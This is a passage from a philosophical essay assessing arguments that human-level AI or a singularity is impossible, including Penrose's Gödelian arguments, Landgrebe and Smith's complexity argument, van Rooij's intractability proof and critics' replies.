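The point about evolution is a good reason to doubt that the brain contains a specialised mathematical algorithm. But natural selection could also have favoured a general method of learning that a computer could run, and people might then have applied it to mathematics. Penrose therefore needs a separate reason to think that understanding can't be computational, and he returns to Gödel's theorem to supply it. Chalmers adds that the algorithm might resemble a simulation of a whole brain, or a neural network, rather than a list of axioms that mathematicians could inspect one by one. People could then rely on it without being able to analyse it.

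Penrose replies that even if a robot mathematician were too complicated for anyone to understand, its makers would know the procedures they had used to train it. He argues that the robots could work out from these procedures which formal system described their own most secure beliefs, and would then reach a contradiction. This seems to overestimate what knowledge of the training procedure can prove. Knowing exactly how a network learned does not prove that all its future answers will be true, even if it is very careful about which ones it calls certain.

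Critics also pointed to human error. The AI researcher Drew McDermott cited Alfred Kempe's proof of the four-colour theorem, which mathematicians accepted from 1879 until Percy Heawood found the mistake in 1890. Penrose replies that mathematicians can correct such errors, and that his concern is what they could establish in principle. He also warns that if mathematical reasoning were fundamentally unsound, most of science would collapse. One corrected mistake doesn't make mathematics unsound, but Penrose's reply defends only the claim that an ideal mathematician would be reliable, and a computer might match a reliable mathematician.

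*Shadows of the Mind* (1994) contains a new argument, which Chalmers considers much stronger. It doesn't require anyone to inspect a system and see that it is sound:

1. Suppose that a formal system F captures all the mathematical reasoning open to me. For short, "I am F".
2. My reasoning is sound, so F is sound. Let F′ be F with "I am F" added as an assumption. If I am F, then F′ is sound too.
3. The Gödel sentence of F′ must therefore be true.
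4. I have just worked this out by reasoning from the assumption that I am F. Since F′ is supposed to capture exactly that kind of reasoning, F′ should be able to prove its own Gödel sentence.
5. No sound system can do this, so I am not F. The same argument works for any other system.

Chalmers traces the contradiction to step 2, in which I assume that my reasoning is sound. Using a result suggested by Daryl McCullough, he shows that this assumption can itself lead to a contradiction. The argument uses a sentence H that is true if and only if I do not believe H. If I believed H, I would notice that I believed it, but I would also conclude from H that I didn't, so my beliefs would be inconsistent. I am certain that my beliefs are consistent, so I conclude that I do not believe H. That conclusion is equivalent to H, so I now believe H, which contradicts what I just concluded. Since none of this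 depends on my being a computer, the contradiction in Penrose's argument does not justify rejecting the assumption that I am F.

Penrose answers that the problem comes from letting the beliefs be about anything. He restricts his argument to statements that a particular computation never stops. A system that asserted all the true statements of this type, and no false ones, could trust itself without contradiction, because H is not of this type and the system would never have to assert it.

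The example does show that trusting oneself need not lead to paradox, but it does not settle whether the rest of the argument works, since that includes reasoning about truth and about what "I" can prove. Koellner (2018), in *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, II*, formalised the argument in a theory of truth and provability and found it invalid there. In that theory nobody can prove or refute the claim that the mind is not a machine. *Penrose's New Argument and Paradox* reports that no consistent theory allows a straightforward formalisation of the argument. A future version might escape these results, but Penrose has not yet shown that the mind does anything a computer cannot.

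### Non-computable processes in the brain

Penrose thinks the mind is physical but that computation can't explain it. If mathematicians can do what no computer can, and mathematicians are physical, some physical process must be non-computable. He looks for this process in quantum theory, which allows a particle to be in a superposition, a combination of several states. The standard theory has one rule for how superpositions change over time and another for measurements, which produce a single outcome. Penrose thinks these rules are inconsistent and expects a new theory to explain how one outcome emerges. He proposes that superpositions are unstable because their states correspond to slightly different shapes of space-time. When the states differ enough in where the mass is, the superposition would collapse into one of them, whether or not anyone measures it.

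Penrose and the anaesthesiologist Stuart Hameroff suggest that this happens in microtubules, tiny protein tubes inside cells. The molecules in a microtubule can take different shapes, and many of them might enter a superposition together. The selection of one combination could then alter the strengths of many connections between neurons at once, across thousands of cells. Penrose thinks the selection could be non-computable, so that no computer could work out which combination would result.

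Penrose admitted in 1996 that the new theory did not yet exist and that his reasons for expecting it to be non-computable were far from conclusive. The most similar proposals by other physicists treat the selection as random. Randomness would not be enough for him, because an endless series of coin tosses, though almost certain to be non-computable, doesn't help anyone prove a theorem. He would also have to explain how the selections in a mathematician's brain favour true statements.

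Penrose's own logic makes the missing physics harder to identify, because Gödel's method applies to more than ordinary computers. A computer with an "oracle", a device that always correctly reports whether an ordinary program will stop, can do things that no Turing machine can, but a version of Gödel's argument applies to it as well. Penrose accepts that the missing physics would have to go beyond oracles of this type, and beyond an endless series of more powerful ones. If the argument is that general, it is hard to see what law-governed process could satisfy it, and he concedes that this leads into "very nebulous areas of mathematical logic".

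Some objections are biological. The physicist Stanley Klein argued that the brain is too warm, and its proteins too floppy, for quantum effects to influence the firing of neurons. Penrose agreed that a fundamental problem was explaining how a superposition could survive in microtubules and spread from one neuron to another.

Even if Penrose is right about all of this, the brain would still be a mechanical system in Chalmers's sense, and engineers could try to build the same process into an artificial one, perhaps by growing microtubules or finding another material that behaves the same way. His conclusion would still matter for today's AI, which runs on ordinary computers and so could not reach human understanding by getting bigger. He predicted that a computer without genuine understanding would usually be "found out" under sensitive enough questioning, and the mathematical proofs that AI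 systems produced in 2026 bear directly on that prediction. If it were correct, engineers would need different hardware, but they might still succeed.

### Bringsjord's two arguments

Bringsjord, who defended the theological objection to thinking machines, also used the theory of computability against Chalmers's argument for a singularity. He distinguishes systems that can do only what a Turing machine can do from more powerful ones, which could, for example, solve the halting problem. His main argument is that a system at the Turing level can never create one above it, so a series of machines that began with ordinary AI would stay at that level and never reach superintelligence. He also argues that people are above the Turing level while AI is confined to it, so AI can't even equal us.

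One of Chalmers's two replies to the main argument is that a system can become far more intelligent without leaving the Turing level. If people are at that level, so are mice, apes and Einstein, and Bringsjord gives no reason to think that Einstein was near the top of it. A machine as far beyond Einstein as Einstein was beyond a mouse might still be a Turing machine. Bringsjord's argument works only if "superintelligent" means "able to compute what no Turing machine can", which is not what most people mean by it. Ewert's argument about halting detectors relies on a similar definition.

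The other reply is that an ordinary computer might be able to build a more powerful machine. Computability theory rules this out only if the computer has nothing to work with except its own resources and digital inputs. If nature contains a non-computable process, an AI system that controlled a laboratory could discover it and send computable instructions to robot arms, which would assemble a device that used it. Similarly, people often build tools that do things their own bodies can't.

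Chalmers sees little reason to believe Bringsjord's claim that people are above the Turing level. Bringsjord has elsewhere supported the claim with arguments from Gödel's theorem, but those fail for the reasons already given. Chalmers adds that even if people are above the Turing level, AI need not stay below it. If we are natural systems, our extra power presumably comes from natural processes, and engineers might use the same processes in a machine. Bringsjord assumes that people have only Turing-level resources for creating AI, which is odd if people are above that level.

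Chalmers's replies about using non-computable processes assume that those processes are part of nature. Someone who attributed the extra power to a non-physical soul could reject these replies, though not his point that intelligence can grow a long way within the Turing level. But their argument would then depend on the existence of souls, for which the mathematics of computability provides no evidence.

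### Gödel's either-or

Gödel drew a weaker conclusion than Lucas or Penrose. In a 1951 lecture he argued that the human mind surpasses every finite machine, even in pure mathematics, or there are mathematical problems that no human mind could solve, or both. Koellner reconstructs the reasoning with three collections of statements: T, the mathematical truths; K, everything that an idealised human mind could prove; and F, the theorems of some formal system. The reconstruction assumes that the idealised mind proves only truths.

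1. Suppose that the mind is equivalent to a machine, so that K = F for some system F.
2. Every statement in K is true, so every theorem of F is true and F is consistent.
3. "F is consistent" is therefore a truth, but by the second incompleteness theorem it is not in F.
4. Since K = F, it is not in K either. Its negation isn't in K, because its negation is false.
5. There is therefore a mathematical truth that the idealised mind can neither prove nor disprove.

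Gödel believed that the mind surpasses every machine, but he didn't think he had proved it. He thought that if it does, the mind's workings must go beyond those of the brain, which appeared to him to be a finite machine. Penrose avoids that conclusion by supposing that the brain isn't a machine of that kind.

Koellner then uses a formal theory to test how much more anyone could prove. The theory is generous to Lucas. Its idealised mind knows every truth of elementary logic, including some with more symbols than there are particles in the observable universe. The logicians William Reinhardt and Timothy Carlson worked out which claims about minds and machines are compatible with its axioms:

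| Claim | Compatible with the axioms? |
|---|---|
| Some machine proves exactly what the idealised mind can prove | Yes |
| The idealised mind knows that some machine does so | Yes |
| There is a particular machine that the idealised mind knows to do so | No |

The last two claims are easy to confuse, but someone can know that a lottery has a winning ticket without knowing which ticket it is. Similarly, the idealised mind could know that it was equivalent to a machine but could not know which machine. Lucas and the early Penrose have a good argument against the claim in the last row, but they treat it as an argument against the claim in the first. To rule out the first claim, they would need assumptions beyond both Gödel's theorem and Koellner's axioms.

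"Know" here means to prove with mathematical certainty by the mind's own reasoning. Gödel's theorem doesn't prevent scientists from gathering ordinary evidence that a particular program matches human mathematicians, for instance by studying brains or by comparing the program's results with theirs over many years. Engineers also don't need to know that a program matches a human mind before they can build it. If they trained one that did, the theorem would only prevent them from proving both that it captured everything people can prove and that it never made a mistake.

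## The argument that brains are too complex to model

Lucas and Penrose tried to show that minds can do something no computer can. People who reject their arguments may still think brains are too complicated for anyone ever to engineer a mind. Jobst Landgrebe, a scientist who founded a German AI company, and the philosopher Barry Smith have developed this idea into an argument that human-level AI is mathematically impossible.

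Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, call their view of the mind "nomological monism" and describe it as a version of strict materialism. They accept that the brain obeys the laws of physics but deny that anyone can turn those laws into a working model of it. They think the same is true of every other organism and of inanimate nature. They therefore argue that minds resist engineering without claiming that minds differ fundamentally from physical systems.

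### The argument step by step

Landgrebe and Smith, in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, argue as follows:

1. Human-level AI would need an intelligence at least comparable to a person's.
2. The only way to engineer this is to emulate the human brain and nervous system in software.
3. To emulate a system's behaviour, engineers need a mathematical model that predicts it.
4. Nobody can build such a model of a complex system.
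5. The human brain and nervous system form a complex system.
6. Engineers therefore cannot emulate them, and human-level AI is impossible.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so a critic has to reject at least one of them. Most of the dispute is about whether emulating the brain is the only way to engineer intelligence and whether the brain is too complex to model.

Faster chips and more memory wouldn't help, because a computer can only run a model that somebody, or some training procedure, has already found. Landgrebe and Smith think this rules out even a machine with the general intelligence of a crow. They distinguish three kinds of impossibility: what today's technology can't do, what would break the laws of physics, and what is impossible "for a priori reasons of mathematics", such as a general solution to the halting problem. They mainly mean the third kind.

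Landgrebe and Smith argue that neuroscience is far from having the necessary models. They point out that its standard textbook has 1,696 pages and almost no mathematics, and they add that this is not about to change. The textbook is good evidence about the present state of neuroscience, but it doesn't show that the mathematics won't be developed later. A book on mechanics from 1650 would have contained no calculus because calculus had not yet been invented.

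### Complex systems and ergodicity

Landgrebe and Smith call something a "logic system" if explicit equations capture its behaviour. In a complex system, by contrast, the parts and their interactions change over time. The parts depend on one another, and several physical forces act on them at once. Energy keeps flowing through the system, so it never settles into equilibrium. It can respond differently to the same event in different contexts, and it has no fixed range of possible states. Conversation has many of these features. What someone means by "fine" depends on who asked and what they were arguing about earlier, and the answer changes the context for what comes next.

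The formal part of the argument concerns ergodicity. Suppose that a quantity X varies by chance. The process is ergodic with respect to X if

lim (T→∞) (1/T) ∫₀ᵀ X(t) dt = E[X].

The left side is the average of X over a very long time in a single history, and the right side is the average over all possible histories. In an ergodic process, watching one history for long enough shows what is typical of all of them. Landgrebe and Smith's example is an idealised bottle of water at rest, in which every molecule is equally likely to be anywhere in the bottle over time. They say that heating or shaking the bottle makes its behaviour non-ergodic.

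They also borrow a gamble from the physicist Ole Peters. In each round, a fair coin decides whether a player's wealth is multiplied by 1.5 or by 0.6. The average multiplier is ½ × 1.5 + ½ × 0.6 = 1.05, so the average wealth of a very large group grows by 5 percent a round. But a player who wins once and loses once has 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9 of the original stake. That is a factor of √0.9, or about 0.949, per round, so a single player's wealth shrinks by about 5 percent a round in the long run. For players who start with $100, the two figures soon move far apart:

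| Rounds | Average over all possible players | Player with equal wins and losses |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | $110.25 | $90 |
| 10 | $163 | $59 |
| 100 | about $13,150 | $0.52 |

A few extremely lucky players pull the average up. After 100 rounds, a player needs at least 56 wins to come out ahead, and only about one in seven manages it. Anyone who used the group's average to predict their own future would be badly wrong.

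The gamble is clearly non-ergodic, but it is also easy to model. Its rule fits in one sentence, and a program that watched a few hundred rounds could work it out and then calculate the odds for levels of wealth it had never seen. Landgrebe and Smith accept that the gamble is unusually simple, and say it does not generalise to real complex systems because those lack "regularity", or recurrent patterns. Non-ergodicity alone therefore doesn't make a process impossible to model. They also need to show that human behaviour has too few recurrent patterns for a machine to learn from. It clearly has some, since they acknowledge that language models have learned to produce mostly correct syntax.

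### Why training on the past is supposed to fail

Engineers train a network by reducing its average error on a set of examples,

(1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ),

where f(xᵢ) is the network's answer to example i, yᵢ is the right answer, and ℓ measures how far apart they are. A low average is a reliable guide to future performance only if future cases come from the same distribution as the examples, with the same kinds of case in the same proportions. Landgrebe and Smith argue that this never holds for human behaviour. People and their surroundings keep producing situations that the past did not contain, so no sample of past behaviour is adequate, however large. They make a similar complaint about benchmarks, which they think mostly test models on material like their training data.

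Trained systems lose their usual guarantee when the world changes, which is a good reason to expect them to do worse in unfamiliar situations than their test scores suggest. But they won't necessarily fail. A doctor who trained in the 1990s had never seen Covid-19 when it appeared, but she could still reason from what she knew about viruses and lungs. Some things stay the same even when the situation is new, and a learner that has picked up on them can often cope.

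People also have to learn from limited experience of a changing world. Nobody has lived through a representative sample of all possible conversations, and children learn to talk from a tiny fraction of them. Landgrebe and Smith say that the brain can respond adequately to non-ergodic processes "without any preparation", and they call this ability intelligence. As materialists, they must also accept that a physical system has this ability, so they need a reason why people could never build another one that does.

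The argument is that computers need mathematical models and brains don't, because a brain is itself a complex system, whereas a computer only carries out calculations that somebody has specified or a training procedure has found. This would be a serious limit if a program had to contain a model of every situation it would meet. But a pocket calculator gives the right answer to sums that nobody has typed before, because it applies a fixed rule to new inputs. Conversation is much harder than arithmetic and may not have such rules. Whether people handle new situations by using something stable that a machine could also learn depends on how people think, and the definition of ergodicity doesn't settle it.

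Landgrebe and Smith themselves describe how DeepMind's Go program went beyond its examples by playing against itself and finding new strategies. They think this method works only in confined settings with fixed rules, such as board games. They may be right, but that is a narrower claim than saying trained machines can never produce anything their examples lacked.

### Two theoretical replies

Some defenders of neural networks appeal to the universal approximation theorem. In 1989, George Cybenko and, separately, Kurt Hornik and colleagues proved that a network with a single layer of units between input and output can approximate any continuous function on a bounded region as closely as desired, given enough units. If intelligent behaviour is a function from inputs to outputs, it seems to follow that some network behaves intelligently.

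Landgrebe and Smith have three answers. The theorem shows that a suitable network exists, but not that training on a finite set of examples will find it. It applies only to bounded regions, whereas the situations people face are open-ended. It also assumes a fixed function, and they doubt that human behaviour is one, since people may answer the same question differently on different days. A defender could count a person's whole past as part of the input, which might restore a fixed function, but then no set of examples could cover more than a tiny fraction of the possible inputs. Landgrebe and Smith are right that the theorem doesn't prove that human-level AI is possible, but their answers don't prove it impossible, because training sometimes finds good networks for problems with far more possible inputs than examples.

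The other reply comes from physics. The physicist David Deutsch proposed in 1985 that a universal computing machine can perfectly simulate any finite physical system. This is now called the Church-Turing-Deutsch principle, and it goes well beyond the Church-Turing thesis, which is only about step-by-step procedures. Deutsch showed that ordinary Turing machines can't satisfy the principle for quantum systems in the strict sense he intended, so he introduced the idea of a universal quantum computer, which can. The argument for human-level AI is then short:

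1. The brain is a finite physical system.
2. It changes over time according to physical laws. In quantum mechanics, the operator U(t) = e^(−iHt/ħ) gives the change in a closed system, where H, the Hamiltonian, represents the system's energy.
3. By Deutsch's principle, a universal quantum computer can simulate this change as precisely as anyone likes.

Landgrebe and Smith object that the principle is a conjecture, not a theorem. They also point out that nobody could run the simulation without knowing H, the starting state of roughly 10²⁶ interacting particles, and the surroundings the brain constantly exchanges energy and information with. This is a strong objection to copying a brain particle by particle. It is weaker against people who hope to copy neurons and their connections, because they assume that most of the detail about particles doesn't matter.

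Landgrebe and Smith add that even an exact simulation of one brain would reproduce only one history of a non-ergodic system, so it couldn't predict an open environment. But the original brain can't do that either. If a simulated physicist did everything the real one does, engineers would have built human-level AI, even if the simulation couldn't predict its environment.

These answers also change what "impossible" means. Landgrebe and Smith write that being able to simulate a brain in principle is compatible with the "in-practice unobtainability" of the models. Such models may stay out of reach forever, but that is different from the kind of impossibility mathematicians have proved for the halting problem.

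### Rapaport's objections

Rapaport, a computer scientist at the same university as Smith, makes this ambiguity his main objection. He separates two claims that step 4 might be making:

- Nobody currently knows a mathematical method for modelling complex systems.
- There cannot be any such method.

The argument needs the stronger claim, but Rapaport thinks Landgrebe and Smith give evidence only for the weaker one. They go through existing methods and explain why each fails, whereas the proof about the halting problem derives a contradiction. They also often limit their conclusions to "known" models or "existing" mathematics. Rapaport points out that they miss options even in a simpler case. They list three types of logic that a computer can handle, and he names three more, including one that researchers at their own university had worked on for decades.

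Landgrebe and Smith don't expect a new method because they think it would have to be a bigger advance than the invention of calculus. They cite Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg as having concluded that it would never come. Rapaport calls this an appeal to authority and replies that our hunter-gatherer ancestors couldn't have imagined calculus. He also quotes one of Landgrebe and Smith's main sources, a textbook in which Stefan Thurner and colleagues call complex systems "algorithmic" and reject the idea that nobody will ever understand them.

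He seems clearly right that Landgrebe and Smith have not proved an impossibility. They could make the weaker claim that the necessary mathematics is very unlikely to be found, and the failure of many able people to find it would be some evidence for that, but the claim would then be a forecast. Their comparison with perpetual motion machines would also be misleading, because those machines would break well-established laws of physics, and they have identified no law that human-level AI would break.

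Rapaport notices that they almost define a complex system as one that nobody can model well enough to make reliable predictions. Under that definition, step 4 is automatically true, but step 5 assumes what they need to prove, that nobody can model the brain. If they instead define complex systems by features such as changing parts and flows of energy, the brain clearly qualifies, but they need to prove that nobody can ever model a system with those features.

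Rapaport next objects that engineers don't need a perfect model. Landgrebe and Smith say that self-driving cars need the kind of reliability that a mathematical proof provides. Rapaport replies that human drivers aren't that reliable, and that a car is good enough if it has fewer serious accidents than they do. Landgrebe and Smith also predict that machines will miss puns and give routine answers to urgent cries for help, but Rapaport points out that people sometimes do this too. In his view, human intelligence covers a range, and a machine only has to fall within it.

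He goes further and argues that imperfect models may be necessary. Any model has to leave things out, and a mind that tried to take everything into account would never act. A hot-air balloonist doesn't need to know the path of every atom of gas in the balloon, and would only be distracted by it.

Landgrebe and Smith demand so much accuracy because, they say, even a good approximation of a complex system will move exponentially further from reality as time passes. This is a real problem for predicting a system far into the future without checking on it, but less of a problem for a machine that keeps receiving new information. A driver, for example, can see the car in front braking even though she can't predict where every car will be in ten minutes.

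Rapaport also rejects step 2, that emulating the brain is the only route to human-level AI. He compares the argument to saying that people can reach the moon only by ladder and that no ladder is long enough, when in fact they went by rocket. He suggests that engineers might combine trained networks with explicit programming of common sense, or raise a machine from "childhood" among people, as Turing proposed. Landgrebe and Smith say they considered and rejected other strategies, but they would also have to rule out strategies nobody has thought of yet.

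Step 2 is less certain than it looks because "emulation" can mean two things. Landgrebe and Smith define it as using one thing to imitate the behaviour of another. Human-level AI probably does have to emulate people to some extent in that sense, but it could produce the behaviour in a different way from the brain, so the difficulty of modelling a brain might not matter. If emulation means copying what happens inside the brain, the difficulty matters a great deal, but then step 2 is no longer obvious.

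Landgrebe and Smith also say that nobody can describe exactly how the basic physical forces combine in certain systems. Rapaport points out that their examples include steam engines and computers, which people build anyway.

### A proof that learning human behaviour is intractable

Landgrebe and Smith accept that a large enough network has the capacity for intelligent behaviour but deny that anyone could train it to behave that way. This position is common. In *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, Guerzhoy (2026) sorts arguments about the limits of language models by the type of limit they involve, and finds that a surprising number amount to the claim that models cannot learn human-level language from a feasible amount of data.

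*Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (van Rooij, Guest and colleagues, 2024) offers a formal proof, which Landgrebe and Smith do not. It assumes for the sake of argument that human thought is a form of computation, so a program that behaves like a person must exist. It claims that finding such a program by learning from data is intractable, which means that the time and other resources required grow so fast with the size of the problem that no realistic amount would be enough. For example, if a method needed twice as many steps for every extra binary digit of input, an input of 300 digits would take about 10⁹⁰ steps, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

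They imagine an engineer, Dr Ingenia, who can collect as many examples as she has time for. Each consists of a situation s and something a person might do in it. She has to find a program A, no longer than some fixed limit, that behaves like a person. If B is the set of all possible behaviours and B_s is the set of human-like ones in situation s, the program must satisfy

Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s| / |B| + ε.

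For instance, if five out of 100 behaviours would be human-like, random guessing succeeds 5 percent of the time, and the program only has to do slightly better. The engineer doesn't have to find such a program every time, as long as her chance of success isn't negligible. Her data contain no errors or bias, and she can use any method of learning, including ones nobody has invented yet. Van Rooij and colleagues reason that if the task is intractable even under these conditions, it must be at least as hard for real engineers.

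The proof relies on a puzzle that the computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara had already shown to be intractable. Someone receives pairs (x, y), where x is a string of binary digits and y is a single digit. Either some short, fast program always predicts y from x, or no short program does noticeably better than guessing. The task is to say which. The proof then runs as follows:

1. Suppose that Dr Ingenia has a fast method of learning human-like behaviour.
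2. Give her method the pairs from the puzzle, treating each x as a situation and each y as a behaviour.
3. Test the resulting program on new pairs. If it beats chance, a perfect program exists. If it doesn't, none does.
4. This would solve the puzzle quickly, which is impossible. So she has no such method.

Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any AI system built in the next few decades will be at best a "decoy", which seems human but goes wrong in an enormous number of situations. They say that anyone who finds an AI system very human-like hasn't tested it critically enough. This is a reasonable inference if their proof is sound, but otherwise it's risky, because people could use it to dismiss any good result as a sign of a bad test.

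The theorem also concerns only human-like behaviour. A machine can outdo people without imitating them, just as a Go program can win with moves that no person would play.

### What is wrong with the proof

Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, finds a gap in the proof at the step where the engineer's method receives the puzzle's pairs. Her method only has to learn human behaviour, but the pairs can follow almost any pattern, including ones that have nothing to do with people. There is no reason to expect the method to work on them, so its failure would not be a contradiction. Guerzhoy concludes that the proof shows only that no method can efficiently learn every pattern, which computer scientists have known since the 1980s. His reply later appeared in *Computational Brain & Behavior*, which had published the original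 paper.

To make the error easier to see, he applies the proof to ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, instead of human behaviour. The proof uses no facts about people, so it would work equally well here, and it would show that no machine can feasibly learn to classify the photographs. But machines learned to do this years ago. The same reasoning would even show that machines can't learn to tell dark pictures from bright ones.

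Human behaviour is far from arbitrary. People who play chess mostly make legal moves, and people who write English mostly produce recognisable words. Engineers can design learning systems to suit a particular kind of structure. Convolutional networks, for example, learn from photographs relatively easily because their design fits the way natural images are organised. Perhaps no design fits human behaviour as well, but van Rooij and colleagues have not shown this. Special cases of a hard problem can also be easy. Checking whether a long list of logical conditions can all be true together is intractable in general, as far as anyone knows, but easy if each condition involves only two items.

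Van Rooij and colleagues do require that a computer be able to generate examples of the patterns efficiently. Guerzhoy replies that this still allows patterns that nobody has shown to occur in human behaviour, such as the output of functions that cryptographers design to be unpredictable. Allowing such patterns also undermines the idea that Dr Ingenia's task is easier than the real one. Her perfect data make it easier, but having to cope with these patterns may make it much harder.

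A defender of the proof might answer that people can carry out cryptographic procedures with pen and paper, so these patterns are part of human behaviour. Guerzhoy considers someone who encrypts each message with a new secret random key. No machine could learn to predict the encrypted messages without the keys, but other people couldn't either, so this failure wouldn't make a machine less intelligent than a person. To repair the proof, van Rooij and colleagues would need a part of human behaviour that is both impossible to learn efficiently and important for intelligence.

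Guerzhoy's criticism seems to invalidate the proof as it stands. He does not claim that machines can learn human behaviour efficiently, because nobody has proved that either. A proof either way would need an exact mathematical description of human behaviour, and none exists.

In his 2026 paper, Guerzhoy adds an argument from evolution. If people are entirely physical, a physical process on Earth produced beings with human-level language. If producing such beings is intractable, then either something extraordinarily unlikely happened here, or computer scientists are wrong in their widely held but unproven belief that certain problems have no fast solution. He would sooner doubt the belief. A simpler possibility is that producing such beings was never intractable.

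Van Rooij and colleagues could fairly reply that evolution did not learn from examples of human behaviour, and that it had a whole planet and billions of years. Evolution's success is therefore no evidence that engineers will succeed within decades. But Dr Ingenia is allowed to use any method, including artificial evolution, and billions of years on one planet is a tiny amount of computation compared with the 10⁹⁰ steps the problem needs.

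## Whether the case against a singularity needs this claim

Landgrebe and Smith deny that human-level AI is possible, yet they accept that the brain is entirely physical. So one can reject a singularity without believing that minds differ in kind from physical systems. The other half of the difference claim, that engineering cannot produce what minds do, is harder to give up, because anyone who does so admits that people might build a machine as capable as themselves and then has to explain why that machine could not build a better one.

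### Why the claim can seem unavoidable

Chalmers offers two arguments that human-level AI will exist. One relies on brain emulation:

1. The human brain is a machine.
2. People will have the capacity to emulate this machine before long.
3. If they emulate it, there will be AI.
4. Absent defeaters, then, there will be AI before long.

He uses "machine" to mean a mechanical system, and he supports step 1 by pointing out that every other organ of the body appears to be one. For step 2, he argues that a simulation can reproduce the smallest physical processes to any degree of accuracy, which would be enough to emulate the whole brain. Step 3 is nearly true by definition, because he measures intelligence by behaviour and an emulation reproduces a person's general patterns of behaviour.

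The table shows where some of the critics part company with him.

| Step | Who rejects it | Why | How much of the difference claim they use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Interactionist dualists who think nobody can imitate or make a soul | Something non-physical changes what people do | Both halves |
| 2 | Penrose | The brain uses physics that no computer can follow | A difference from computers only |
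| 2 | Landgrebe and Smith | The brain is too complex to model | The resistance to engineering |
| 3 | Searle and Block | The emulation might lack understanding or intelligence | Neither half, since they set no limit on performance |

Many people who never mention souls still doubt step 2. The science writer Roger Highfield (2026), in *Digital machines can't even simulate simple chaos faithfully*, warns against the "breezy assumption" that digital computation can reproduce anything a brain does. He thinks people pay too little attention to the difference between digital and analogue systems. But an emulation, as Sandberg and Bostrom define it, doesn't have to follow one brain's exact path. And if analogue processes turned out to matter, engineers could build analogue machines.

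The cultural theorist Arkady Plotnitsky objected that the brain may be too complex for anyone to emulate soon. Chalmers replied that he was allowing centuries. He guessed that by 2100 people would be able to simulate individual cells and their connections very well. He added a century for anything else that matters inside neurons and another for the body and its surroundings. He admitted these estimates aren't science, but they show that his argument depends little on rapid progress.

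His other argument starts from evolution:

1. Evolution produced human-level intelligence, mechanically and without miracles.
2. If it did, people can produce AI before long.
3. Absent defeaters, then, there will be AI before long.

Evolution had no foresight, so designers who have some should be able to get the same result much faster. Someone who thinks God gives each person a soul will reject step 1. So will someone who thinks evolution succeeded only through extraordinary luck, and that objection doesn't require minds to be fundamentally different from physical systems. Others may reject step 2 because they think evolution needed a history too complicated to repeat.

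The worry that evolution was lucky is more serious than it first appears. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom pointed out that anyone who asks how hard it is to evolve intelligence must live somewhere it evolved, and this would be true even if it almost never evolves. Octopuses provide some independent evidence, because they evolved considerable intelligence separately from mammals, but they don't show that going from there to human-level intelligence was easy. After this exchange, Chalmers decided to give the evolutionary argument a secondary role. That seems right, and it weakens his case only slightly, because even if evolution was lucky, people now have working brains to copy.

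Getting from human-level AI to superintelligence also requires that intelligence above the human level be possible. Chalmers thinks it would be surprising if evolution had recently reached the maximum. In *Is Superintelligence Impossible?*, a debate with the philosopher Daniel Dennett, he estimated that about a hundred billion human minds have existed and called them "the tiniest corner" of the space of possible minds. This is a good reason to expect other kinds of mind, but a weaker reason to expect better ones, because the rest of the space could be full of minds that are merely different or worse.

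If all of this is right, people can build a machine as intelligent as they are, and nothing obvious prevents them from building a more intelligent one. The claim that minds differ fundamentally from physical systems then looks like the only remaining argument that a singularity is impossible.

### Vinge on Penrose and Searle

Vinge came close to drawing that conclusion. He expected greater-than-human intelligence to arrive between 2005 and 2030, but he also imagined a world in which it never did. Vinge (1993) wrote in *Technological Singularity* that if Penrose's or Searle's critique is valid, "we might never see a Singularity". In the world he imagined, people would have some very powerful machines, but nothing would ever "wake up", and computer hardware would stop improving in the early 2000s because nobody could automate the design work needed for further improvements.

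Vinge also thought a singularity might never happen if single neurons turned out to do far more computing than most people believed. Computers in 1992 might then have been ten orders of magnitude less powerful than the brain. That would be a shortage of computing power, so at least one of the obstacles Vinge listed doesn't require minds to be fundamentally different from physical systems.

Vinge's remark treats two possible failures as one. A machine might fail to wake up, or it might fail to do design work, and only the second would stop machines from improving one another. Searle's critique concerns only the first, since he stipulates that the Chinese room's answers are perfect. So Vinge was wrong about Searle, unless a singularity by definition requires machines that are awake. More recent doubts about machine consciousness tend to be limited in the same way. Seth, Block and Tononi (2026),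 in *Three reasons why AI is not conscious and perhaps never will be*, argue that intelligence alone is not enough for subjective experience, which leaves open how intelligent a machine without experience could become.

Vinge's remark fits Penrose better, because Penrose does expect computers to fall short in what they can do. In an interview in *The ascendancy of man* (Patel, 1995), Penrose granted that computers do many things people can't, but asked how anyone would know that a machine's computations were of any use. He thought that took understanding, which no amount of training would give a neural network. Yet he also said that people who knew how to harness the right physics could in principle build a "genuinely intelligent" non-human device, though not by computing, and that he was not placing this beyond "some future science". If Penrose is right, a singularity would require physicists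 to find the new theory and engineers to learn to use it. They may never do either, so Vinge's "might" is fair, but Penrose does not conclude that a singularity is impossible.

### When each improvement is smaller than the last

Chalmers's argument has two more steps after human-level AI, and both could fail even if minds are entirely physical. Chalmers counted about seven wholeheartedly sceptical commentaries among the 26 on his paper, and none, as he describes them, relied on the existence of a soul. Bringsjord argued from the theory of computability and Plotnitsky from complexity. Others thought AI would leave out something essential to human intelligence, such as a body or a culture. Chalmers replied that engineers could give a robot both.

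The AI researcher Drew McDermott instead questioned the last step, from AI somewhat more intelligent than people to superintelligence. That step depends on the proportionality thesis, that more intelligence brings proportionately more skill at designing intelligent systems. Chalmers calls this his most crucial assumption and gives an example of how it might fail, in which a 10 percent gain in one generation leads to only 5 percent in the next and 2.5 percent in the one after.

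The table shows this example and two others. In each, a designer whose intelligence is 100 on some scale first builds a system that is 10 percent more intelligent.

| Generation | Gains of 10% every time | Gains of 10%, 5%, 2.5%, 1.25%... | Gains of 10%, 5%, 3.3%, 2.5%... |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 110 | 110 | 110 |
| 3 | 133 | 118 | 119 |
| 10 | 259 | 121 | 133 |
| 50 | 11,739 | 121 | 156 |

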